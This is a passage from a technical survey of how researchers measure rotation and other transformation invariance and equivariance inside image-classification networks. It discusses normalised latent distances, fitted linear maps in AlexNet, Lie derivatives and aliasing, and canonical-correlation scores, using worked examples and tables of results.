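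The denominator is necessary because raw distances depend on an arbitrary scale. Doubling every activation in the latent space and halving the classifier's weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged but doubles the distances. The denominator doubles too, so the ratio stays the same.

A deviation of 0 means exact invariance. No invariance gives a value of about 0.7, not 1, at least for Euclidean distance in a space of many dimensions. This is because the average squared distance between random points is twice their average squared distance from their centre. If the rotated versions of one image scatter as widely as unrelated images do, the ratio is therefore about 1/√2.

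For the main experiment, Kvinge and colleagues used rotations in steps of 45° and randomly rotated handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They left out the 9s, because an upside-down 9 looks like a 6, and put a circular mask over each image so its corners wouldn't reveal the rotation. They trained ten conventional convolutional networks and ten with rotation-equivariant layers, all on rotated digits, and every network classified more than 98 per cent of the test images correctly. They computed each deviation from 50 images and used 200 more points to estimate the typical distance.

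The equivariant networks were modestly more invariant in latent space than the conventional ones, as measured by Euclidean distance. The conventional networks became more invariant during training without their individual layers becoming more equivariant.

### Untrained networks

At the output, a classifier uses the softmax function to turn its scores into a probability for each class. To measure deviation there, Kvinge and colleagues compare each rotated version's output with the orbit average using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This softmax deviation is not divided by a corresponding value for unrelated inputs.

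The omission matters when the comparison includes networks with random weights. Kvinge and colleagues tested untrained conventional networks alongside the two trained types, on digits and on less familiar images (noisy, blurred and inverted digits, characters from other scripts, and greyscale photographs). The untrained networks were much less invariant than either trained type in latent space, but far more invariant than both at the output.

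Kvinge and colleagues suspect that untrained networks are simply insensitive to their input, and a small calculation supports this. Suppose an untrained two-class network gives one class an average probability of 50 per cent over the orbit, and 51 per cent at one angle. The divergence is about 0.0002. A trained network that averages 90 per cent and reaches 99 per cent at one angle has a divergence of about 0.07, roughly 350 times larger, even if it names the right class at every angle. The untrained network scores better because its outputs stay near 50 per cent whatever the image. Dividing each network's divergence by its typical divergence between unrelated images would test the explanation directly.

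The latent result also shows that a later stage can vary far less than an earlier one. If one layer is exactly invariant, all later layers are too, because their only input is that layer's unchanged activations. The converse does not hold, since Kvinge and colleagues prove that a network can be invariant overall when neither its feature extractor nor its classifier is.

### Euclidean distance or cosine similarity

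When Kvinge and colleagues replaced Euclidean distance with cosine similarity, the order of the trained networks reversed, and the conventional networks came out as more invariant than those with equivariant layers. Without the denominator, the order reversed again.

Their second explanation for this is the more convincing one. The equivariant networks pull the versions of one image closer together, while the conventional networks push different images further apart, and a ratio rewards either. (Their first is that equivariant layers preserve exact lengths, which cosine similarity ignores.)

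The way they normalise cosine similarity may also contribute. They divide one similarity by another, which isn't the same as dividing one distance by another. Take two invented networks:

| Network | Similarity within an orbit | Similarity between images | Ratio of similarities | Ratio of cosine distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.1 | 0.01/0.10 = 0.1 |
| Q | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.9 | 0.05/0.50 = 0.1 |

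Network P has the tighter orbits, but Q scores much higher on the ratio of similarities, where higher means more invariant. If each similarity is subtracted from 1 to give a distance, the two networks tie. The ratio of similarities also becomes unstable when unrelated images have a similarity close to zero.

The reversal also occurs with photographs. Kvinge and colleagues compared four networks on photographs and their mirror images. SimCLR, whose training explicitly rewards similar representations for an image and its reflection, was the most invariant by both distance measures. DINO also learns without labels, but how it ranked against the two networks trained with labels depended on the measure. A ranking by one measure alone is therefore weak evidence, because a small difference between networks may not hold under another measure, though a large one can.

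### Recent vision models

Tissue slides are a good test case because they have no right way up. In *Are the Latent Representations of Foundation Models for Pathology Invariant to Rotation?*, Elphick, Turajlic and Yang (2024) rotated patches of kidney tumour slides in steps of 15°. They compared twelve models by the cosine distance between a patch and its rotated version, and by the overlap between the ten nearest neighbours of each.

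| Measure | Most invariant | Least invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour overlap (higher is better) | PathDino, 0.85 | Virchow, 0.53 |
| Cosine distance (lower is better) | Hibou-L, 0.016 | Phikon2, 0.145 |

The measures disagree about which models rank highest and lowest. Cosine distance has no baseline here, so a model that gives all patches similar representations gets a good score. Neighbour overlap doesn't reward that, but it compares originals only with originals and rotated patches only with rotated patches. If rotation moved every representation by the same large amount, the neighbours would stay the same and the overlap would be perfect, even though the representations weren't invariant. Models trained on rotated patches did significantly better on both measures. The worst angles were 45°, 135°, 225° and 315°, which Elphick and colleagues attribute to slight changes at the corners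 of the patches.

In *Transformation Behavior of Images in Latent Space*, Zöllner, Motiwala and colleagues (2026) applied flips, crops and colour changes to tiles from colon tumour slides. They divided each shift in the representation by a baseline, the average distance between random tiles. None of the seven models was fully invariant to any of the transformations, but every average shift was smaller than this baseline. Colour changes moved the representations more than flips and crops did, although there is no common unit for comparing the size of a colour change with that of a flip. The sensitivity to colour may matter in practice because slide scanners differ slightly in colour.

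One of the seven models was trained on everyday photographs rather than slides. Flips affected it more than they affected the other models, and vertical flips had a larger effect than horizontal ones. This fits its training data, since everyday photographs have a definite top and bottom, while left and right matter less.

The random baseline is also fairly lenient. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) instead divides by the average distance between photographs of the same category. A ratio of 1 means that an altered photograph of a dog is as far from the original as other dog photographs are on average. This is a stricter comparison than one with a random photograph, which might show a bridge.

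A high similarity curve is easy to overinterpret without a baseline. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) rotated letters and characters and plotted the raw cosine similarity to the upright version for four image encoders. Similarity fell most steeply in DINOv2 and stayed relatively high in SigLIP and in the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images. Yet the complete Qwen model recognised only about 2 per cent of rotated Times New Roman letters as rotations of the original. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the encoder appears to retain the invariance and that the signal is lost when processing passes to the language model.

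That may be so, but the encoder might also give similar representations to any two thin black shapes on a white background. Comparing different letters would help to tell which explanation is right. If the representation of an A is about as similar to that of a K as to that of a rotated A, the high curve mostly reflects insensitivity.

Invariance doesn't increase steadily with depth in large models, either. Lin and colleagues found that in ResNet-101, a deep convolutional classifier, it stays low through the intermediate layers and recovers slightly at the output. In *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025) tested instead whether layers preserve orientation. They trained a small classifier on pairs of representations to distinguish a rotated object from its mirror image, which is impossible if the representation discards orientation entirely.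 Accuracy typically peaked in the middle layers and declined towards the end.

The vision transformer trained on category labels did worse than most of the models trained without them, possibly because training on labels rewards a network for ignoring pose. However, low accuracy on this task doesn't prove invariance. Accuracy would also be low if a layer barely reacted to the objects, or if it encoded orientation in a form the small classifier couldn't extract.

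## Equivariance as a fitted map between activations

A layer that is not invariant to rotation may still change in an orderly way when the image rotates. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, test for this directly. For each transformation g, they fit one map M_g that should satisfy

φ(gx) ≈ M_g φ(x) for every image x.

Here φ is the representation, called f in earlier sections, and M_g is an estimate of the hidden action. For a quarter turn, the experimenter records the activations for many photographs and their rotated copies, fits M_g to these pairs, and tests it on photographs not used in the fitting.

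### Why existence shows nothing

Any layer that keeps all inputs distinct has an exact M_g = φ∘g∘φ⁻¹ (read from right to left), which recovers the image, transforms it and runs the network again. Even a layer that encrypted its input would have one, as long as decryption was possible in principle, so only the form of the map can be informative. Lenc and Vedaldi require M_g to be simple and the same for every image. In practice, "simple" means affine, so the map multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant vector. They choose this form because whatever uses the representation, such as a linear classifier or the next layer's filters, usually starts with a linear operation too.

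Neither requirement is enough alone. The formula φ∘g∘φ⁻¹ works for every image, but it may be as complicated as the network itself. For any single image with non-zero activations, some matrix turns φ(x) into φ(gx) exactly. In a layer with d activations, one matrix can do this for up to d images at once, provided that none of their activation vectors is a weighted sum of the others. A perfect linear fit to 100,000 photographs in a layer with 290,000 activations could therefore be no evidence of equivariance.

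### A million coefficients

Lenc and Vedaldi ran into this problem on a small scale with HOG (histogram of oriented gradients), a hand-designed representation from before deep learning. HOG divides an image into small square cells and records how strong the edges in each cell are at each of several orientations. HOG is a good test case because the right map is sometimes known. Turning the image upside down only reorders the numbers, so M_g is a permutation. A quarter turn is only approximately a permutation, because most versions of HOG use nine orientation bins spaced 20° apart, so a 90° rotation shifts orientations by four and a half bins.

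They predicted a block of 5 by 5 cells from a block of 9 by 9, using 1,000 photographs for fitting and another 1,000 for testing. Even this small map has about a million coefficients. Plain least squares, which only minimises the error on the fitting images, overfitted badly. Ridge regression, which also penalises large coefficients, did better. A sparse method that allowed only five non-zero coefficients for each predicted number did best. For the half turn, it had zero error on the test images, while the other two methods failed to find the permutation.

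Least squares failed because there were too few photographs to determine its coefficients. Five coefficients were about 0.2 per cent of those available for each predicted number, so least squares had to fit about 2,500 coefficients per number from only 1,000 photographs. Many solutions fit such data perfectly, and least squares does not favour the permutation among them. The sparse method does, because a permutation needs only one coefficient per number. A failed fit is therefore weak evidence against equivariance. HOG is exactly equivariant to a half turn, but an experimenter who had tried only least squares might have concluded that it is not.

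Predicting each cell from only nearby cells also helps. For a 45° rotation, Lenc and Vedaldi used only the 3 by 3 cells nearest to where each cell's content came from, and the three methods then performed about equally well. On blocks of 9 by 9 cells, this restriction cut the time for the sparse fit from 281 seconds to 13.

To check that the maps were useful, they trained a linear classifier to tell cats' faces from dogs', then rotated the test images. The classifier soon failed as the angle increased, but when they applied the map to the HOG features, it did nearly as well at every angle as on upright faces.

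### The transformation layer and its two losses

For AlexNet's five convolutional layers, Conv1 to Conv5, Lenc and Vedaldi built locality into the map. Their transformation layer first applies the transformation to each channel's grid of activations, as if the grid were an image. It then mixes the channels with a bank of small filters that are the same at every position. Mixing is needed in cases like the W and M channels in the first section, where activity has to move from one channel to another. With 96 channels and 3 × 3 filters, the mixing stage has 96 × 96 × 9 weights, or about 83,000. An unrestricted matrix on 290,000 activations would have 84 billion.

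The experimenter can fit the map's filters with either of two losses. The reconstruction loss is the distance between the predicted activations, M_gφ(x), and the real ones, φ(gx). The task loss instead measures classification errors. The experimenter shows the network a transformed image, inserts the map partway up to undo the transformation, and lets the remaining layers classify the result. Training adjusts the map to reduce these errors, while the network's own weights stay frozen.

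On upside-down photographs, sparse maps fitted by reconstruction had lower reconstruction error than maps fitted on the task at every layer tested. The two kinds of map gave similar classification accuracy up to Conv2, but the task-fitted maps gave much higher accuracy from Conv3 onwards.

The longer journal version, *Understanding Image Representations by Measuring Their Equivariance and Equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2018), measures the distance after the step that sets negative activations to zero, since errors in negative values might not matter. That distance does not predict classification well either. A plausible reason is that a distance weights errors in all directions equally, while the later layers react strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others.

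*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) gives a reason for caution about relying on the task loss alone. Stitching layers are fitted maps that connect the lower part of one network to the upper part of another. When Balogh and Jelasity trained these maps on the task, they could indicate very high similarity between distant layers known to work differently. Within a single network, some layers often came out as more similar to a given layer than that layer was to itself. Balogh and Jelasity explain that such training tends to create activations that happen to give good classifications but are unlike any the network normally produces.

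Their experiments compare layers, not transformed images, but a transformation layer trained on the task is fitted the same way. A map that restores accuracy may therefore only partly capture how the input transformation changes the activations, and may partly be adjusting them so that the network classifies correctly. The most convincing maps do well on both losses, as the sparse maps did at Conv1 and Conv2.

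### Repairing AlexNet

AlexNet dates from 2012 and is now mainly of historical interest, but the results still demonstrate the method clearly. The table gives the top-1 error with maps fitted on the task. This is the percentage of ImageNet photographs for which the network's top prediction is wrong. The error on unaltered photographs is 43 per cent.

| Map inserted at | Horizontal flip | Vertical flip | Shrinking to half the area | Quarter turn |
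|---|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 44 | 75 | 61 | 75 |
| Conv1 | 43 | 43 | 45 | 44 |
| Conv2 | 45 | 46 | 48 | 46 |
| Conv3 | 45 | 46 | 49 | 47 |
| Conv4 | 44 | 48 | 49 | 49 |
| Conv5 | 44 | 51 | 50 | 53 |

A vertical flip lowers accuracy by 32 percentage points. A map fitted at Conv1 recovers the full loss, while one fitted at Conv5 recovers 24 points. Lenc and Vedaldi suggest that deeper layers are more specialised, so a perfect correction may be impossible there for transformations absent from training. The journal version adds that spatial resolution matters. Maps were harder to find for the fully connected layers of AlexNet and VGG-16, while the deep layers of ResNet-50, which keeps its spatial grids until late, were easier to correct. Lin and colleagues, whose score needs no fitted map, also find that equivariance falls with depth in convolutional networks.

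According to the study's text, a learned map for horizontal flips or rescaling does no better than leaving the features unchanged. The table supports this for flips, but with shrinking, performance drops 18 points without a map, and the maps recover most of that loss. The statement makes more sense if "unchanged" still allows activations to move to their new positions, as long as channels aren't mixed.

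The study also tests whether one map works for all images. Lenc and Vedaldi fitted maps on photographs without cats and used them to estimate how far a cat's face was rotated. On randomly rotated faces, always guessing the same angle gave an average error of 87°. Rotating the image to every candidate angle and recomputing the Conv3 features reduced the error to 13.2°. Computing the features once and applying the fitted maps gave 15.0° in about an eighth of the time. Lenc and Vedaldi fitted these maps by minimizing the reconstruction loss, so Balogh and Jelasity's objection does not apply to the maps.

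### Counting invariant channels

A fitted map also shows which channels a transformation leaves alone. Each row of the mixing matrix holds the weights that predict one channel of the transformed image from all the channels of the original. If a channel is invariant, nearly all the weight in its row falls on the channel itself, in the diagonal entry. Lenc and Vedaldi turn this into a count:

1. Score each channel by dividing the length of its row by the length of the same row without the diagonal entry. A row with 0.9 on the diagonal and 0.3 elsewhere scores 0.95/0.3, or about 3.2. With the two numbers swapped, it scores about 1.05.
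2. Take the p highest-scoring channels and replace their rows, so that each channel is predicted from itself alone, times a constant.
3. Accept the change if classification gets no more than 5 per cent worse.
4. Report the largest p that passes.

| Layer | Invariant to a horizontal flip | Invariant to a quarter turn |
|---|---|---|
| Conv1 | 54% | 44% |
| Conv2 | 51% | 11% |
| Conv3 | 62% | 31% |
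| Conv4 | 89% | 26% |
| Conv5 | 99.6% | 22% |

At Conv5, 255 of the 256 channels are invariant to a horizontal flip, but only 56 are invariant to a quarter turn. The training data explain much of the difference, since they contain objects facing both ways but few lying on their side. Invariance can also decrease with depth, as it does from Conv1 to Conv2. Lenc and Vedaldi explain that pooling between the layers can break the invariance of the channels below.

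"Invariant" has a narrower meaning here than in the previous section. The transformation layer has already moved every grid into place, so a channel counts as invariant if its grid only turns with the picture. A detector of round blobs qualifies, although its activation at any fixed position changes. A channel whose activations all halve can also qualify, because of the constant in step 2. The count may also include channels that the later layers hardly use, since replacing the row for such a channel barely affects the network's output.

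The journal version has a simpler check, which moves the grids into place without mixing the channels. For horizontal flips, this worked better in deeper layers, as one would expect if the channels become invariant. It did harm in the early layers, which Lenc and Vedaldi call "anti-invariant". The harm arises because a flip turns a "/" edge into a "\" edge, and moving the grids back restores the edge's position but leaves its activation in the channel for the wrong tilt. The upper layers then receive something stranger than an ordinary mirror image, like a picture whose parts are in the right places but individually mirrored.

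### A stricter test from mouse cortex

The mouse study from the first section, *Bridging tuning and invariance with equivariant neuronal representations*, seems to contradict all this, because common convolutional networks failed its test of equivariance to rotation. In the study's framework, rotating the image in the plane must cause a corresponding rotation of the representation, and "fully tuned" and "fully invariant" are two ends of one scale.

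The edge units show how one rule can cover the whole scale from tuned to invariant. With a third unit whose activation, c, depends on which object is in the picture but not on its orientation, the representation becomes (cos θ, sin θ, c). Turning the object rotates this vector around the third axis, whatever the value of c. The cosine similarity between the upright and upside-down versions is (c² − 1)/(c² + 1), which rises from −1 when c is 0 (fully tuned) to 0 when c is 1 and 0.8 when c is 3 (mostly invariant).

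The study proposes that biological neurons commonly reach invariance gradually in this way, through structured tuning. Its evidence comes from three animals, and the stimulus file that Hoeller and colleagues released lists 10,200 presentations of the 2,760 images, fewer than four per image on average.

The AlexNet and mouse results need not conflict, because they concern different maps. Lenc and Vedaldi accept any affine map with the right local structure, while the mouse result concerns rotations, which are linear maps that preserve all lengths and angles. Suppose the second edge unit has activation 3 sin θ instead of sin θ. A quarter turn then takes the pair of activations (a, b) to (−b/3, 3a). This map is linear, exact and the same for every edge, so the pair passes Lenc and Vedaldi's test. But it fails the rotation test, because its length grows from 1 at 0° to 3 at 90°.

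Dividing the second unit's activation by 3 would make the pair pass both tests, and the next layer could compensate for the change. So a network can fail the stricter test just because of how its units are scaled.

*Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* uses a third definition of equivariance, in which transforming the image must transform each channel's grid in the same way, with no exchange between channels. Convolutional networks are generally not equivariant to rotation or reflection in this sense, because a single asymmetric filter in the first layer is enough to break it. This is consistent with the harm done by moving AlexNet's early grids without mixing the channels.

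The criteria for success also differ: the AlexNet study mostly tests whether the network can still classify the image, while the mouse study examines the geometry of the activations. Probably both are right, and rotating the image changes a convolutional network's activations in a way that is largely linear but not a rigid rotation. Fitting both kinds of map to the same activations would test this directly.

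### Current vision models

In *How Far Does a Shared Linear Map Go?*, Krey, Neukirch and Strodthoff (2026) fit maps in three newer networks: ConvNeXt (convolutional) and SwinV2 (a transformer), both trained on labels, and DINOv3, trained without labels. Each map is a single matrix plus a constant, applied separately to the activation vector at each position. For rotations and mirror images, they first move the vectors to their rotated or mirrored positions, as in the transformation layer.

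They compare this map with three more flexible ones: a small nonlinear network at each position, a convolutional network that also uses neighbouring positions, and a transformer that uses the whole grid. This comparison, which the AlexNet study lacked, shows how much one loses by using only a linear map.

For ConvNeXt and SwinV2, the loss was often small. Linear maps reproduced rotations, mirror images and colour changes well at all depths. They also worked for many changes with no simple geometric description, such as painting a car blue or turning on its headlights, which Krey and colleagues made with an image editor that follows written instructions. The hardest changes were painting a solid rectangle over the image and adding an object, such as a teddy bear in the middle of a bed. The convolutional and transformer maps often did better on these, presumably because a map applied to one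 position at a time has little information about where the middle of the bed is. DINOv3 gave less consistent results, with a marked drop at one intermediate stage.

Some of these edits have no inverse. Nobody can recover the colours from a greyscale picture, and turning on headlights gives the same image whether they were off or already on. The edits therefore don't form a group, but one can still fit a map, because the method only requires a definite output image for each input image.

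In the two networks trained on labels, the linear map's performance generally got closer to that of the flexible maps in deeper layers, whereas AlexNet's maps got worse with depth. These trends are compatible because a linear map can perform as well as a transformer when both perform poorly. Edits to the picture's content also worked best in the deepest layers, which mostly represent that content.

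To judge the edits, Krey and colleagues turned the predicted activations back into images with a diffusion model and asked a vision-language model whether each edit had worked. Similarity between predicted and real activations was a poor guide to success. On bedroom photographs, a successful edit typically had higher similarity than a failed one in only about 61 per cent of comparisons. This resembles the gap between reconstruction and classification in AlexNet. The diffusion model may also repair flawed activations, and Krey and colleagues accept that they cannot separate its contribution from the map's.

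Their matrices are also relevant to the disagreement with the mouse study. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions, and for a rotation they all equal 1. Krey and colleagues use entropy to measure how close the values are to being equal. In ConvNeXt's last stage, which has 1,024 channels, equal values would give an entropy of 6.93. The fitted maps had entropies between 5.4 and 6.5, which correspond to about 220 to 670 equal values. The geometric transformations other than the horizontal mirror all stayed below 5.8, which corresponds to about 330.

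The linear maps that work for rotated images are far from rigid rotations. This is consistent with the two studies having tested different things, but doesn't prove it, because regression shrinks the directions it cannot predict well and would produce some unevenness even if the true hidden action were a rotation.

### Applying a map more than once

Fitting each map separately does not test whether the maps share the group structure of the transformations. For example, applying the map for a quarter turn four times should leave the activations unchanged. Small errors compound, so a map that wrongly shrinks one direction by 10 per cent per quarter turn shrinks it by 34 per cent over a full turn.

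*Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) builds this structure into the fit. It learns one matrix for each of two basic transformations and uses powers of that matrix for repeated applications. Both matrices start as the identity, so the fit starts from invariance and departs from it only as needed to fit the data.

Lyu, Liu and Yan (2026), in *On the Intrinsic Limits of Transformer Image Embeddings in Non-Solvable Spatial Reasoning*, test composition directly by applying linear probes recursively to the representations of vision transformers. The representations held up for transformations whose order doesn't matter, such as shifts, but degraded over longer chains of transformations such as rotations of a solid object. Lyu and colleagues argue that the architecture causes this degradation, because a transformer has a fixed depth and computing the result of a long chain of such rotations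 is widely believed to require depth that grows with the length of the chain.

The argument has a gap, however, because the network doesn't have to work out the chain of turns. It receives only the final image, and an object turned fifty times looks exactly like one turned once into the same pose. Errors that build up in the fitted maps could explain some of the decline, though they would affect shifts as well. The maps also cannot predict surfaces of the object that the original image didn't show.

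## Measuring equivariance without fitting a map

Fitting a map takes many images, and a poor fit may only mean that the map had the wrong form. Instead, an experimenter can assume a particular hidden action and measure how far the activations depart from it. Another option is to leave the action open and test whether the activations before and after the transformation determine one another, or have the same geometry. Assuming an action gives a sharper measurement, but a wrong assumption makes an equivariant layer appear to fail. This is partly why researchers disagree about whether data augmentation, which means training a network on randomly transformed copies of its inputs, makes the layers equivariant.

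### The Lie derivative

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, assume an action. They transform the input by a small amount t, run the network, and apply the inverse of the assumed action to the output. If the network is equivariant and the assumption is right, the result is f(x) for every t. The Lie derivative is the rate at which the result starts to change as t moves away from zero:

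Lf(x) = d/dt [ρ(t)⁻¹ f(g(t)x)] at t = 0

Here g(t) is the transformation by amount t, such as a rotation by t radians, and ρ(t) is the assumed action.

The two edge units from the first section have activations cos θ and sin θ, and turning the edge by t rotates this pair by t. If the experimenter takes ρ(t) to be this rotation, its inverse returns the pair to its starting value, and the Lie derivative is zero. If the experimenter assumes invariance instead, ρ(t) is the identity, and the derivative is (−sin θ, cos θ), which has length 1 at every angle. Whether the activations count as equivariant therefore depends on which ρ(t) the experimenter assumes.

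Gruver and colleagues square the length of the derivative, divide by the number of outputs and average over images to get a single number, which they call the local equivariance error (LEE). For the edge units, the LEE is 0 with the right action and 0.5 with the wrong one.

If the derivative at t = 0 is zero for every input, including all the rotated ones, then large rotations such as 90° cause no error either, because a large rotation consists of many tiny ones. This argument doesn't cover mirror images, which no series of small steps can reach. It also requires the derivative to be exactly zero. If it is only small, the errors may build up or cancel over a large rotation.

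### Tracing the error to layers

The Lie derivative obeys a chain rule. For a layer h followed by a layer f,

L(f∘h)(x) = (Lf)(h(x)) + J · (Lh)(x)

where J, the Jacobian, is the matrix of rates at which f's outputs change with its inputs. The first term is the error that f itself introduces. The second is the error from h, after f has magnified or shrunk it. Applying the rule repeatedly splits a whole network's error into one term per layer. A layer with a large error can still contribute little to the total if the layers above barely react to it.

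The terms are vectors and can partly cancel, so their lengths, which Gruver and colleagues plot, can add up to more than the total error. The split also depends on the actions assumed for the intermediate layers. They assume that each grid of activations moves with the picture and keeps its channel. Changing that assumption would move error from one layer to its neighbour without affecting the total. The assumption is sound for shifts, but rotating a picture also moves activity between channels, so the layers' shares of the rotation error are less certain.

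In convolutional networks, much of the equivariance error came from downsampling and from the nonlinear functions between layers. In vision transformers, the largest single source was cutting the image into patches at the start, and the other nonlinear parts, including self-attention, contributed roughly equal amounts. In ResNet-50, each layer's share of the error was almost the same for shifts as for other smooth distortions, although convolution is designed to be equivariant only to shifts. Gruver and colleagues take this as evidence that aliasing causes the error in both cases.

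### Aliasing

Aliasing occurs when a grid is too coarse for the pattern it samples. Suppose a wave of brightness repeats 6 times across an image, but a layer keeps only 8 samples across, which can represent at most 4 cycles. Subtracting the number of samples from the number of cycles gives 6 − 8 = −2. The layer therefore records a wave of 2 cycles, and the minus sign means that this wave moves in the opposite direction to the image when the image shifts.

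| Shift of the image | First four samples | Apparent shift of the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, −1, 0 | None |
| ⅓ of a sample spacing to the right | 0, −1, 0, 1 | 1 spacing to the left |
| 1 spacing to the right | 0, 1, 0, −1 | 1 spacing to the right |

In the second row, the pattern moves three times as far as the image and in the opposite direction. The same effect makes wheels seem to turn backwards in films. The layers above can't correct this from these samples alone, because an image with 6 cycles and one with 2 can produce the same samples.

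The third row is correct, so this layer would appear perfectly equivariant in a sweep that used only whole-spacing steps. Gruver and colleagues note that tests using whole-pixel shifts miss aliasing for this reason.

They also prove a formula for the error. For a shift at speed v in one dimension, the squared length of the Lie derivative is a sum of terms (2π)²v²H²(a − n)², one for each wave in the image. H is the strength of the wave, n is its true number of cycles, and a is the number it appears to have. In the example, a − n is −8. For a wave that the grid can represent, a equals n and the term is zero.

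Nonlinear functions cause aliasing because they create higher-frequency waves. Squaring a wave of 3 cycles produces one of 6 cycles plus a constant. Setting negative values to zero, as many networks do, also adds a 6-cycle component. A grid of 8 samples can represent the 3-cycle wave but not the 6-cycle one.

### 410 image classifiers

Gruver and colleagues computed the Lie derivative for 410 pretrained image classifiers, assuming that the output should be invariant. More accurate models had lower equivariance errors for shifts, rotations and shears. At a given accuracy, convolutional networks did not differ significantly in these errors from models without convolutional equivariance to shifts, such as vision transformers. They explain that all these architectures share components that cause aliasing, and that a large, well-trained model of any kind can learn equivariance from its data.

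Blur-Pool, a well-known architectural fix that filters out the highest frequencies before downsampling, lowered ResNet-50's equivariance error, but larger models, more data and modern training methods could lower it further. One improved training recipe relies heavily on Mixup and CutMix, which combine pairs of training images and have no obvious connection to shifts.

Scale and data could improve both equivariance and accuracy, so the link between them doesn't show that equivariance makes models accurate. Confidence may also contribute to the link if the error is measured on class probabilities. In a two-class model, the probability p changes at a rate of p(1 − p) as the underlying score changes, which is 0.21 when p is 0.7 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. A more confident model could therefore have a lower error even if its underlying scores moved just as much. However, Gruver and colleagues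 found similar trends with two other measures, using shifts of up to 10 pixels. One was whether the predicted class stayed the same, which depends less directly on confidence.

Models were less equivariant on test photographs than on training photographs, and less still on tissue slides and retinal images, which are far from their training data. The gaps were similar for convolutional networks and transformers. By the same calculation, lower confidence on unfamiliar images might account for some of the drop in equivariance.

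Gruver and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer on randomly rotated digits, and it misclassified 1.14 per cent of the test images. Among networks designed for rotation equivariance, an early one misclassified 2.28 per cent and the best misclassified 0.68 per cent. Pretraining made up for most of the transformer's lack of built-in rotation equivariance, at least on this easy task.

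### Errors from the warping itself

The warping can damage the image before it reaches the network. Gruver and colleagues use bilinear interpolation, which computes each new pixel as a weighted average of nearby old ones, and fill gaps at the border with reflected parts of the image. Border effects shrink as the shift gets smaller, which is an advantage of measuring the rate of change at zero shift. Aliasing still affects this measurement because it changes the rate itself.

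Schlesinger and colleagues measured the error that rotation itself introduces by comparing raw images with rotated copies, without a network. They used a similarity score called CKA (explained below) and took the shortfall from a perfect score as the error. On a grid of 29 by 29 pixels, the error was exactly zero for quarter turns and about 0.0001 at other angles. A layer built to be equivariant to sixteen rotations had an error about three times as large at the rotations that required interpolation. Both errors vanished on a grid of 113 by 113 pixels, so the layer's apparent failure at those angles was a sampling artefact. Between its sixteen angles, the layer's error peaked at about 0.04, which is hundreds of times the raw-image error and too large to be a sampling artefact.

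Quarter turns are therefore a useful control, though the network's structure must also allow an exact turn. *REViT-v2* (Zaheer, Moon and Park, 2026) describes a transformer that computes attention within square windows. Quarter turns map complete windows onto complete windows only if the feature grid's side length is divisible by the window's.

They tested this equivariant design with random weights. After the first layers, the average error was 0.00014 for quarter turns and 0.0015 for a group that also includes 45° turns, which they attribute to interpolation. Interpolation is probably not the whole explanation, because a version built for quarter turns and mirror images had an error of 0.0013, and neither transformation needs interpolation.

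### Canonical correlations

SEIS, the method of Lin and colleagues, leaves the spatial part of the hidden action open. It has four steps:

1. Record a layer's activations for a batch of images, and arrange them in a table with one row per grid position and one column for each channel of each image. Make a second table for the transformed images.
2. Keep only the main patterns in each table, enough to account for 99 per cent of the variation.
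3. Find a weighted combination of positions in each table such that the two combinations correlate as strongly as possible across the columns. Then find further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. This is canonical correlation analysis.
4. Average the correlations to get the equivariance score. For the invariance score, multiply each correlation by the cosine similarity between the two sets of weights, ignoring its sign, and average the results.

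If a transformation moves a pattern from the left position to the right one, the left position in the first table correlates perfectly with the right position in the second. The weights, (1, 0) and (0, 1), have a cosine similarity of 0, so this pair adds to the equivariance score but not to the invariance score.

However, the invariance score can be ambiguous. If two positions swap their contents and vary independently by equal amounts, "left plus right" and "left minus right" are equally good combinations. Their weights match those of their partners apart from sign, which would give the same activations an invariance score of 1. Exact ties are unlikely in real networks, but near-ties could make the score unstable.

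Lin and colleagues tested ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 categories. They used rotations of up to 15°, shifts of up to 5 per cent and scale changes of up to 10 per cent. Equivariance was about 0.95 in the early layers and fell with depth, while invariance rose from about 0.11 to 0.34. Both scores settled within the first 10 of 200 passes through the training data.

They then trained networks with and without augmentation of the same kind. Augmentation raised equivariance in the deeper layers from about 0.45 to about 0.62 and invariance in the deepest layer from about 0.28 to about 0.41, so it did not trade one for the other. The size of the effect is less certain, because invariance in the deepest layer was 0.34 in the earlier experiment, and they don't mention using augmentation there. If they used none, two apparently similar networks differed by 0.06, almost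 half the effect of augmentation on invariance.

Augmentation also increased equivariance in networks that label every pixel of an image. These networks compress the image and then expand it. In an early layer of the expanding part, equivariance was about 0.63 with augmentation and 0.44 without. Lin and colleagues also trained one network both to classify images and to label their pixels. Its most compressed layer scored higher on equivariance and invariance than the most compressed layer of a network trained on either task alone.

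A vision transformer had a different profile from convolutional networks. Its equivariance rose from 0.44 to about 0.59 in the middle layers and fell to 0.47 at the end, while ResNet-101's fell from 0.94 to 0.51. This is compatible with Gruver and colleagues' finding that transformers match convolutional networks, because that finding concerns the output, while SEIS measures how spatial information changes inside the network. Lin and colleagues also leave out the transformer's class token, a vector that gathers information for the final classification.

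SEIS still assumes that each column represents the same channel in both tables. If rotation moves activity from one channel to another, the columns no longer match and the score drops. Schlesinger and colleagues confirmed this with the hidden action of a steerable network, in which rotation mixes channels by design. SEIS scored the correct action as a loss of information.

### Mutual information and a Sobel filter

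Schlesinger and colleagues also describe a test that assumes neither a spatial rule nor fixed channels. Let Y be a layer's output for a random input and Y′ its output for the transformed input. The entropy H(Y) is the average number of bits needed to specify Y. The mutual information I(Y; Y′) is the number of those bits that one saves by already knowing Y′. Normalised mutual information is

NMI = 2I(Y; Y′) / (H(Y) + H(Y′))

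It is 0 if the two outputs are independent and 1 if each determines the other exactly.

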